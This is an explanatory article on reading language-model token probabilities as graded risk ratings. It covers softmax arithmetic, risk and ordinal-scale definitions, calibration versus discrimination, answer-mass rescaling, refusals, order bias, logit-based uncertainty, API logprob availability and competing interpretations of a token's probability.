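# Language Model Token Probabilities as a Measure of Risk

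## What token probabilities and risk ratings are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots write by picking one piece after another according to those probabilities, but people can also use the probabilities directly. For example, a model asked to grade something might print "3" after assigning a probability of 46% to 3 and 36% to 4. A score calculated from both probabilities is finer-grained than the 3 alone. Researchers already use this method when they have models compare chatbot answers, check reasoning or predict survey responses, and it can also produce risk ratings. Evaluating those ratings requires some terms from machine learning and some from risk analysis, and "probability" does not always have the same meaning in the two fields.

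### From a prompt to a probability

Suppose an analyst describes an industrial facility to a model and asks for its risk on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The software splits this prompt into tokens, the units a model works with, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a twelve-word German title by Einstein split into 27 tokens. Each token has an index number, and the model looks up a long list of numbers (a vector) for each index. The layers of the network transform these vectors, and the last layer produces one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative or large, and they have no fixed sum.

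The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential, and therefore their sum, by about 22,000, so the probabilities don't change. A difference of 1 between two logits always makes the token with the higher logit 2.72 times as probable as the other. A logit of 12 on the token "5" therefore doesn't show that the model rates the facility as dangerous, because the token "2" might have a logit of 15.

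Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, or logprob, in place of the probability itself. For the three tokens the logprobs are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with the same gaps as the logits. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logprobs simply add. (Statisticians also use the word "logit" for the logarithm of p/(1−p). The other name for that quantity, log-odds, avoids the confusion.)

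The system chooses a token after computing the probabilities. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the token at 0.245 appears about one time in four. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities by dividing every logit by its value before the softmax. In a four-token example from Jurafsky and Martin, the leading token has a probability of 0.44 at the normal temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, although the network's logits are the same in all three cases. Anyone who compares token probabilities from two systems therefore needs to know the temperature used for each. Once the system has chosen a token, it appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

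These probabilities are "internal" to the model, as people sometimes call them, only in the sense that they exist before a token appears on the screen. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) locates them in the network's final layer, the one closest to the output. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies signals from deeper in the network, uses the probability of the token "YES" as its black-box baseline, meaning a signal that an outsider can get from any commercial service that returns logprobs. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) also disclaims any access to a model's "true belief" and treats the probabilities as measurements of language. A probability of 0.46 on "3" describes how likely that token is to follow the prompt, and the arithmetic doesn't establish whether it is also the probability of something else.

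The model could also write "there is a 46% chance" in its answer. That is a stated probability, which is generated text and need not match the model's token probabilities. Dixon notes that the stated number may reflect a tendency to round or to follow instructions.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Token probabilities depend heavily on how developers trained the model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. After each wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In one early failure that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity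 to a six-year-old. Given the question about the facility, a base model might just as easily produce the next item on an imaginary questionnaire. Analysts avoid this by ending the prompt with text such as "Rating:", which a digit would naturally follow.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Most developers then add training on human preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. As Wagner and Abend explain, pretraining fits the whole distribution of the text, so if writers continue a sentence in one way 70% of the time, the ideal base model gives that continuation a probability of 0.7. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead reward individual responses. A model gets the most reward by putting all the probability on the best response,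 and only a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model limits this. If a tuned model puts 0.95 on "3", some of that confidence may come from its training rather than from anything about the facility. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, found this pattern across 17 models, with the multiple-choice probabilities of base models too spread out and those of tuned models too concentrated.

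### Risk

The standard definition of risk among risk analysts goes back to an article from the nuclear industry's long argument over reactor safety. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) first separates risk from uncertainty. An heir who does not know whether she will inherit one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk, because she stands to lose nothing. The article also separates risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. A tank of chlorine at the analyst's facility is also a hazard, and the risk depends on the valves, the staff and the distance to the nearest houses.

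Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequences. Many engineers prefer a shorter definition. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, mainly defines risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, usually per year. Kaplan and Garrick object to the multiplication. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but a safety regulator would treat them differently. The Delft textbook also acknowledges that a single expected value cannot show whether the danger lies in many small accidents or a few terrible ones.

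Definitions of risk in law and public policy include both probability and severity but don't require multiplying them. The European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Disaster risk* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), adds that the potential losses fall on a particular system, society or community in a specific period of time. Together, these definitions describe risk as the probability and severity of a harmful event for a stated population and period.

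By that standard the analyst's question is incomplete, because it doesn't specify the event, who might suffer from it, or the number of years. The period alone can change the answer. A facility with a 0.5% chance of a serious accident in any one year has a chance of about 2.5% over five years, if the years are independent. A model that receives no period still produces a digit, and its token probabilities don't show which period, if any, the digit refers to.

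### Ratings

A rating is a place on an ordered scale. In the clearest cases, it stands for a quantity that someone has already estimated. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how departments score likelihood for the British government's national register of risks. They estimate the percentage chance that a defined worst-case scenario will occur within five years, or two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, and then convert it to a score from 1 to 5. The UK's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method and scores likelihood and impact separately, so that a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance do not receive the same number.

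These scales have an order, but their steps need not be equal. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), an English county's chart for emergency planning, prints the likelihoods behind its five categories:

| Rating | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | below 0.2% |
| 2 (low) | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 (medium) | 1% to 5% |
| 4 (high) | 5% to 25% |
| 5 (very high) | above 25% |

Each boundary is five times the one before it, so category 2 is less than one percentage point wide and category 4 is twenty points wide. If one facility has a likelihood of 0.1% (rating 1) and another has a likelihood of 40% (rating 5), their average rating is 3, which on this chart means 1% to 5%. But their average likelihood is about 20%, which is a 4.

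Statisticians call categories like these ordinal, and they call numbers with equal steps between them metric. Treating ordinal data as metric is very common, but Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that it can produce differences where none exist, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two averages. They add that an analyst can't be sure of detecting these errors from the metric analysis alone. Staffordshire prints its percentages, but the analyst who asked for "1 (very low) to 5 (very high)" gave the model only an order and a few adjectives, which don't specify how much more risk a 4 is than a 3.

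### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the model scores each of many facilities between 0 and 1, and years later the analyst learns which of them had accidents. The analyst can then check two separate things.

Calibration is how closely scores match observed frequencies. Of all the facilities with a score of 0.3, about 30% should have had an accident. Discrimination is how well the scores rank facilities that had accidents above those that did not. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which Cruz and colleagues describe as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

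Scores can rank facilities perfectly by risk and still be far from the true accident rate. Suppose ten of 100 facilities have an accident, and a model gives 0.9 to those ten and 0.6 to the other ninety. The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1. But the scores imply 54 accidents among the ninety facilities at 0.6, which had none, and the average score of 0.63 is more than six times the true rate of 10%. An inspector with time for only ten visits could use these scores to pick the right ten facilities. An insurer who used them to set premiums would badly overestimate the risk for nearly every customer. Dividing all the scores by ten would lower the average to 0.063 without changing the ranking, since discrimination depends only on order.

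Conversely, a model that gives every facility in this group a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one facility from another. Cruz and colleagues point out that any constant score equal to the average outcome is perfectly calibrated.

A rating from 1 to 5 can discriminate without probabilities, because discrimination requires only a ranking. Its calibration can be checked only if the categories have probabilities attached, not just adjectives. Under Staffordshire's bands, for example, between 5% and 25% of events rated 4 should happen within the period.

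### Why people use token probabilities

One attraction is that they show how close the alternatives came. Here are two invented facilities and the probabilities a model might assign to the five digits:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Facility B | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3 |

The model's probabilities lean towards higher ratings for A and lower ratings for B, but greedy decoding prints the same digit for both. *TrustJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade text, identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistency between the scores a model gives and its choices in direct comparisons. A yes-or-no answer loses even more information. *Auditing the Judge* describes the printed verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying probability that has many ties and loses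 most of the ranking information.

Tied scores make it hard to rank answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined a model that scored four candidate answers so that a system could keep the best. The model wrote only about 20 distinct scores. Two responses had identical scores 67% of the time, and the top score was tied in 99% of cases. When the model compared answers directly in pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the choices improved, so it could evidently distinguish many answers it had scored the same. Token probabilities can also separate tied answers, but breaking ties can improve discrimination without improving calibration. In the same study, confidence taken from logprobs was further from the observed frequencies than probabilities the model wrote out, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.12.

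Token probabilities also take less computation than a written answer, which needs one run of the network, or forward pass, for every token. A page of reasoning can take a thousand passes, while the probabilities of the first answer token take one. Using them assumes that the model would have begun its response with its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this assumption on models that choose the better of two responses. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini opened with something other than a verdict in under 3% of cases, but three Qwen3 models did so in 12% to 49%.

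## How a graded judgement is read from the next-token distribution

To get a graded judgement from a model, an analyst writes a prompt that calls for a short answer, decides which tokens count as answers, and reads their probabilities at the position where the answer should begin. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of tokens that express the same answer and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Every step involves a choice that can change the score, and a bad choice can be hard to notice because the rescaled totals still sum to one.

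### Writing the prompt

The prompt should make an answer the natural next token. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models to rate the motives of Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. Each prompt contained the scenario, a statement about Dr Bauer's motive, a scale from 1 to 6, and an instruction to answer with only a single number. It ended with "Answer:". Wu and Shi then read the probability of each digit as the next token, without generating any text.

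Base models need more guidance in the prompt. For the base version of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, Wu and Shi replaced the instruction with four example ratings from an unrelated survey and ended the prompt with "Rating (1-6):" and a space. The space is needed because Gemma's digit tokens don't include one. Without it, the model would produce the space first and the digit one position later than expected.

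Before using the ratings, Wu and Shi tested the readout on two claims with obvious answers, that Dr Bauer is a physician and that he is a fish. The instruction-tuned model's ratings were 4.90 and 1.00, and the base model's were 5.48 and 2.30. An analyst rating facilities could run the same check on a stationery shop and a leaking chlorine store.

A readout can pass this check and still depend on the prompt's wording. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, had seven models rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. To test for this dependence, they repeated the ratings with ten prompt templates that varied the phrasing, framing, persona and scale.

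### Adding up and rescaling

A vocabulary can contain "Yes", "yes", "YES" and "Yes" with a leading space as four separate tokens. They express the same answer, so their probabilities should be added together. Wu and Shi sum the probabilities of all tokens that decode to a given digit. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify patients' diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW and listed variants of each word in advance.

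For a yes-or-no question, the rescaled score is:

P(Yes) = S(Yes) / (S(Yes) + S(No))

Here S(Yes) is the total probability of all the variants of "Yes", and S(No) is the same for "No". A digit scale works the same way with more answers. If p(k) is the total probability of the tokens for digit k, then on a scale from 1 to 5:

answer mass M = p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)

answer distribution q(k) = p(k) / M

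Suppose the analyst asks about a third facility and the model produces these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Answer distribution | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |

The answer mass is 0.80, and dividing each digit's probability by 0.80 gives the bottom row. The analyst can then take an average or the most probable digit as the rating.

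Leaving out a variant of a digit distorts the result. Suppose the 0.40 on digit 2 consists of 0.31 on the bare digit and 0.09 on the digit with a leading space. An analyst who counts only bare digits finds an answer mass of 0.71 and gives 2 a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.50. The probabilities of the other digits rise, even though the model and the facility are unchanged.

Rescaling preserves the ratios between answers. Digit 2 is twice as probable as digit 3 before and after the division. With only two answers, the logarithm of their ratio is the log-odds, which Liu and colleagues also use. Rescaling removes only the answer mass, so an analyst who publishes the mass with the answer distribution loses no information.

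### Granite Guardian's "probability of risk"

IBM used this method in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), an early safety classifier with two models trained to check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. The prompt contains the message and a definition of one kind of risk, such as violence or social bias, and asks for a "Yes" or "No" answer on whether the message is harmful under that definition. The software adds up the probabilities of the variants of each word among the 20 most probable tokens, takes the logarithms of the two totals and applies a softmax. The softmax undoes the logarithms, so the result is the same as that of the Yes/No formula. If the "Yes" tokens total 0.30 and the "No" tokens 0.50, the "probability of risk" is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375.

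The software finds variants of "Yes" and "No" by searching each token for the string "yes" or "no", ignoring capitals. Taken literally, this rule also counts "not", "now" and "know" as "No". Using a fixed list of accepted tokens avoids this problem.

One of the harmful messages that Padhi and colleagues give as an example is a question about how to figure out the PIN code to a phone. A risk score of 0.9 for that message would mean that "Yes" is much the more probable label under the definition, not that anyone is likely to break into a phone. On a collection of public benchmarks, the larger model had an AUC of 0.871, against 0.841 for the best version of Meta's Llama Guard, but AUC measures only how well the scores rank messages. Padhi and colleagues let the people deploying the model choose the score at which it should block something.

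They also used the scores to pick 1,000 examples for human annotators, all with "Yes" and "No" close to equally probable. They could not have identified those examples from the printed answers alone. In 2026, *Auditing the Judge* applied the same formula to models that check answers to maths problems, with a set of accepted tokens for each verdict.

### Refusals and low answer mass

In the running example, 0.20 of the probability is on tokens other than digits. Some of these tokens may begin a refusal ("I can't assess...") and others a preamble ("Based on the description..."). The answer distribution excludes them, which amounts to assuming that they would have led to the same mix of ratings as the digits.

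The assumption matters little when the answer mass is high. If all the other text would have led to a 2, the probability of 2 would be 0.60, and if none of it would have, 0.40. The rescaled figure of 0.50 lies in between. If each of the five digits had a tenth of its current probability, the answer mass would be 0.08. The answer distribution would be the same, but the probability of 2 could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.96.

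Nguyen and Lin point out that the calculation still produces a rating when the model's most probable reply is a refusal, so they recorded the answer mass for every rating. It averaged at least 0.99 for every model in both cities, so the rescaling hardly affects their results. Wu and Shi decided in advance to exclude any rating with an answer mass below 0.20. This threshold is lenient, since a rating can pass it with 79% of the probability on other text. No rating of their original scenario fell below it. Among 1,260 ratings of short texts that they used to set up their measurements, 23 fell below it for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 40 for the base model.

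They also ran versions of the scenario with an added sentence stating the doctor's motive. In one version, he reported the fraud to the authorities because he wanted to protect the patients, and the answer mass was zero on all 600 prompts. The added sentence made every rating unusable, so low answer mass doesn't necessarily occur at random. If a model tends to refuse when a facility's description is alarming, excluding the refusals removes the most dangerous facilities from the results. An analyst should report how many ratings were excluded and which facilities they came from.

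### Synonyms and split numbers

Some of the missing probability may be on valid answers. The analyst's scale describes 2 as "low", so a model might begin its answer with "Low". If 0.15 of the 0.20 is on that word, counting it as a 2 raises the answer mass to 0.95 and the probability of 2 from 0.50 to 0.58. "Very" is harder to count, because it could begin either "very low" or "very high". Families of variants built to handle capitals and spaces, like those of Liu and colleagues, would still miss a synonym such as "Elevated". The analyst can look at the most probable tokens outside the answer set, then either add the missing words or change the prompt.

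The opposite mistake is to count a token that is only the beginning of a different answer. Nguyen and Lin's scale runs from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). Some tokenisers have a single token for 10, but others split it into "1" and "0". With a split, the probability of "1" at the answer position covers both ends of the scale. The remedy is to read one more position:

P(10) = P("1") × P("0" after "1")

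On a scale from 1 to 10, if the token "1" has a probability of 0.30 and "0" follows it 90% of the time, the rating 10 has a probability of 0.27 and the rating 1 has at most 0.03. An analyst who read only the first token would assign the full 0.30 to the rating 1, "extremely dangerous". Decimals cause the same problem on a scale from 1 to 5, because the token "3" may be the start of "3.5". Percentages are worse because most need two digits. Letters or single digits avoid most of these problems, but they limit how precise the printed answer can be.

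### Order and label bias

In a multiple-choice question, the probability of an answer can depend on its label or its place in the list. *Auditing the Judge* lists position bias among the known faults of models that grade text. Suppose a prompt offers "A. High risk" and "B. Low risk", and the model gives A a probability of 0.70. The analyst then swaps the two descriptions, and the model gives A, now the low-risk option, a probability of 0.60. High risk therefore has a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other.

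The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the two probabilities, which gives 0.55. The same two runs also show the size of the bias, if it adds a fixed amount to the logit of A. The log-odds of high risk are 0.85 in the original order and −0.41 after the swap. Their average, 0.22, is the part that depends on the facility and corresponds to a probability of about 0.555. Half the gap between them, 0.63, is the advantage of being option A. It could come from the letter or from being first in the list, and swapping cancels both.

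A scale of digits is harder to correct, because the digits have a natural order and can't be shuffled. The analyst can reverse the scale so that 1 means very high, although some models may handle the unfamiliar version badly. The analyst can also send the prompt without the facility's description. If the model still strongly favours 3, some of the 3s it gives to real facilities probably have little to do with those facilities.

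Rating one item per prompt removes the items' order as a source of bias. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, scored each of 16 candidate hypotheses in its own prompt to test whether models could pick out the one a paper actually used.

### Answers that follow reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An analyst can still read the probabilities of the digits at the end, but those probabilities depend on everything the model has already written. If the reasoning ends with "so the risk is low", the next digit is almost certain to be 2. That near-certainty comes from the sentence just before the digit, and a second run might produce different reasoning that makes 3 equally certain.

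The probability of a rating before any reasoning starts is an average over all the chains of reasoning that the model could write:

P(rating) = sum of P(reasoning) × P(rating after that reasoning)

No one can list every chain of reasoning, but an analyst can run the model several times at its normal temperature and average the probabilities. If six runs out of ten put 0.99 on 2 and four put 0.99 on 3, the average is about 0.60 on 2 and 0.40 on 3. No single run would have shown this split. This method requires ten chains of reasoning instead of a single forward pass.

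Wu and Shi left Gemma's thinking mode off, which avoided the problem. A score obtained this way comes from the model without reasoning, which may rate the facility differently from the version people use.

### What the softmax discards

The softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level, so logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 30 and 28. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the higher pair reflects more evidence, because logits rise as a model is trained on similar cases. They also note that a low probability does not necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, the most probable name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names were correct.

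Their method, LogTokU, treats the largest logits as amounts of evidence. One of its two components measures how much the model lacks knowledge:

model uncertainty = K / sum of (logit + 1) over the K largest logits

With K = 2, logits of 20 and 18 give 2/40, or 0.050, while logits of 30 and 28 give 2/60, or 0.033. The other component measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the tokens. Ma and colleagues combined the two to predict which answers were correct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across six Llama models, the combined measure's AUC was 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points higher than the best alternative they tested.

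The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. In pretraining, the gradient on each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. The probabilities sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero, and the training objective does not directly push the overall level of the logits up or down. Ma and colleagues accept that this level doesn't affect the probabilities, but they argue that training constrains it anyway. They rewrite the training loss as an evidence term plus terms that limit the size of the logits. The algebra is correct, but the total loss doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount. The level may drift upwards on familiar material as a side effect of how the network's weights change, but this has to be tested for each model.

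Rajwal and colleagues tested raw logits on seven open models, using hypotheses from 1,323 papers. They scored each hypothesis by the average logprob of its tokens and again by the average raw logit, which they call an energy score once its sign is reversed. These are the shares of papers for which the correct hypothesis came first:

| Model | Logprobs | Raw logits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
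| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| All models | 33.1% | 32.8% |

Three models did much better with raw logits than with logprobs and the other four did worse, so the averages are almost the same. Rajwal and colleagues suspect that Gemma 2 did so badly with raw logits because it compresses its final logits into a fixed range. They describe the results for GPT OSS, Phi-4 and Gemma 4 as roughly comparable under the two methods, which understates the drops of about eight points for two of them. The models also agreed much less with raw logits. All seven put the correct hypothesis first for only three papers, compared with 167 when using logprobs.

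For the analyst's facility, raw logits would rank the five digits in the same order as their probabilities. They could add information only in comparisons between facilities, by indicating how familiar each one is to the model. Neither study tested that use, and the mixed results in the table are a good reason to use probabilities unless raw logits have worked well in tests on the same model and task.

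In *Auditing the Judge*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations caught more wrong answers than the probability of "YES" did. When reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, the share of all errors caught was 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points higher with the classifier. But the classifier needs labelled examples and access to the model's weights, and it ranked answers less well when its training examples came from a different dataset.

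### Access to logprobs

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, but in late 2026 commercial services often return less than the method requires.

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position, each with its logprob. It says that the service sometimes returns fewer and that support for settings differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for some GPT-5 models. In another user's tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while requests for more than one failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 but GPT-5.4 mini returned none. An answer distribution needs a logprob for each of the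 five digits, so one per position is not enough.

Logprobs may be unavailable for some of the newest models. According to OpenAI, users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the service still doesn't return logprobs whenever reasoning is on, users can't get them from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request log probabilities (logprobs) for between 1 and 20 alternatives per token from Gemini models on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reports getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another developer found that Google's newer Interactions interface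 has no setting for them.

Limiting the list to the 20 most probable tokens has little effect on a five-point scale, because a missing token can't be more probable than the twentieth, whose probability is at most 0.05 and usually far smaller. On a scale from 0 to 100, a list of 20 can't include every answer.

These restrictions influence which models researchers study. Nguyen and Lin chose only models that gave them a probability for every rating, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4. Wu and Shi also collected ratings from four of Anthropic's Claude models, using the digit each model printed in one sampled answer per prompt. An analyst can estimate the answer distribution from printed answers by asking the same question many times and counting the replies. With 100 replies, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 0.50 will typically be within about 0.05 of that. For a rare "5" with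 a true probability of 0.05, the typical error is about 0.02, so the count might easily be three or seven. The analyst pays for 100 requests and gets a less precise estimate than logprobs would have given in one.

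## What the probability of an answer token can mean

Suppose the analyst replaces the five digits with the words "low", "medium" and "high", and "high" has a probability of 0.7 in the answer distribution. Even if the extraction was flawless, people can take that number to mean four different things:

| Reading | What 0.7 would mean |
|---|---|
| Text frequency | In text like this, "high" comes next 70% of the time |
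| Response | The model answers "high" in 70% of runs |
| Confidence | The model is 70% confident that the facility is high-risk |
| Event | The facility has a 70% chance of an accident |

The response reading is true almost by definition. At a temperature of 1, about 70% of the runs that give one of the three answers will give "high". *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) also states that token probabilities may approximate the answer frequencies from many identical queries. The other readings are claims about the training text, the model's confidence and the facility, and each needs its own evidence.

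The event reading does not fit the answer "high", which names a range of likelihoods rather than an event. On Staffordshire's chart, that range is 5% to 25%. If a model were 70% confident in the label, the accident's likelihood would most probably be within that range, not near 70%. An analyst who wants the probability of an accident has to ask the model about one, for example "Will this facility have a serious accident within five years?", and read the probability of "Yes". Researchers disagree about whether even that probability estimates the chance of the event.

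### How often text continues that way

Pretraining adjusts a base model to match how text continues, so its probabilities are most naturally read as text frequencies. But people don't write about things in proportion to how often they occur. Wagner and Abend cite earlier research in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Writing about industrial accidents is probably just as uneven. A fire at a chemical plant leads to many news stories, while a year without accidents leads to almost none, so a base model continuing a story about a plant could assign far too high a probability to a fire.

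Text also records what people believe, whether or not it is true. Wagner and Abend imagine a model whose answers to "Is Earth flat or round?" match the proportions in a 2022 survey of American adults, with about 10% for "flat". That is a fair estimate of how many people hold the view, but far too high as an estimate of the chance that it is true. A probability of 0.7 on "high" could likewise be the share of safety assessors who would write "high" about such a facility. That share can also understate the chance that the label is right. If many assessors make independent mistakes and 70% of them agree, the majority is more than 70% likely to be correct.

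A token can have a low probability simply because the sentence has many good continuations. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, gave a small base model the words "A computer is not an". The token "airplane" makes the sentence true, but its probability was only 0.0055 because, by their estimate, about 53 continuations were plausible. After "A computer is an", its probability was 0.00003. The difference is informative, but 0.0055 is not the probability that a computer isn't an airplane. Richardson and colleagues therefore rescale token probabilities before using them to measure whether a continuation is valid. A short list of permitted answers reduces this competition between tokens, which is one reason to prefer digits to open-ended descriptions of risk.

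### Wagner and Abend's biased coin

Wagner and Abend base their main argument on the example of a coin biased toward heads. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time. Three ideal models, each built for a different purpose, would assign "heads" three different probabilities.

An answer token's probability can be an estimate of how often writers use that word in that context. When a model completes a sentence such as "The coin landed on", its ideal probabilities match those frequencies. Wagner and Abend point to research in which models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair. If writers also favour heads, an ideal model of text has to reproduce that bias, and its probability for "heads" might be 0.85.

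The second model earns a reward for each correct guess. If it always answers "heads", it is right 70% of the time. If it answers "heads" in 70% of cases and "tails" in 30%, it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The best policy is to give "heads" a probability of 1, and this would be true even if the coin landed heads only 51% of the time.

The third models events, and only this one gives "heads" a probability of 0.7.

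All three models produce probabilities for the same two words, so the output doesn't show which kind of probability it is. Changing the prompt can change the kind. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often it follows those words in text. If the prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best answer is always "are", so its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise earlier studies that treated a gap between these two numbers as a defect in the model.

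They also give a general formula for a prompt about an outcome that nobody has seen yet. It treats the answer as coming from an agent with a belief about the coin and a strategy for turning that belief into a word:

P("heads") = sum over strategies of P(strategy) × P("heads" under that strategy)

The token probability of "heads" equals the coin's true rate of heads if the belief about the coin is correct and the strategy is to answer at random in proportion to that belief. Someone who wanted to be right would instead always name the likelier side. Suppose the probability is split evenly between these two strategies. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, "heads" then has a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. A coin that lands heads 85% of the time would give the same result under the proportional strategy alone, so the analyst can't infer the coin's rate from the token probability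 without knowing the mixture of strategies.

The frequencies in the text would, however, match those of the coin if every text in the training data came from someone who saw the toss and reported it faithfully. Similarly, if a model were trained on complete records that each described a facility and then stated whether it had an accident, training would push the probability of "accident" towards the true rate for similar facilities. General-purpose models instead learn from the web, where the records are incomplete and biased.

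Wagner and Abend use the argument to reinterpret a common finding, that the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models are higher than the rate at which their answers are correct. Researchers usually call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend argue that a good predictor should produce such probabilities, and that calling them a calibration failure is a category error. Under either interpretation, an analyst can't use a token probability of 0.95 as the chance of an accident.

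### Coins, dice and cards in practice

Games of chance directly test the event reading because their correct probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten such tasks, including flipping a coin, rolling a die, drawing a card and picking a Shakespeare play. Each task had a plain version and one that specified the distribution with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Toney-Wails and Wails instructed the models to respond only with the result, collected five answers per version and averaged the token probabilities of those answers.

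Every answer was valid, so neither model rolled a seven. But the probabilities were far from the theoretical ones. Here are seven of the ten tasks, with the plain version first and the specified version second:

| Task | Theoretical | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.999 | 1.0, 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96, 0.924 | 0.3, 0.593 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.978 |
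| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4, 0.13 | 0.6, 0.994 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66, 0.2 | 0.979, 0.4 |
| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.872, 0.7 |
| Month and day | 0.003 | 0.36, 0.028 | 0.6, 0.6 |

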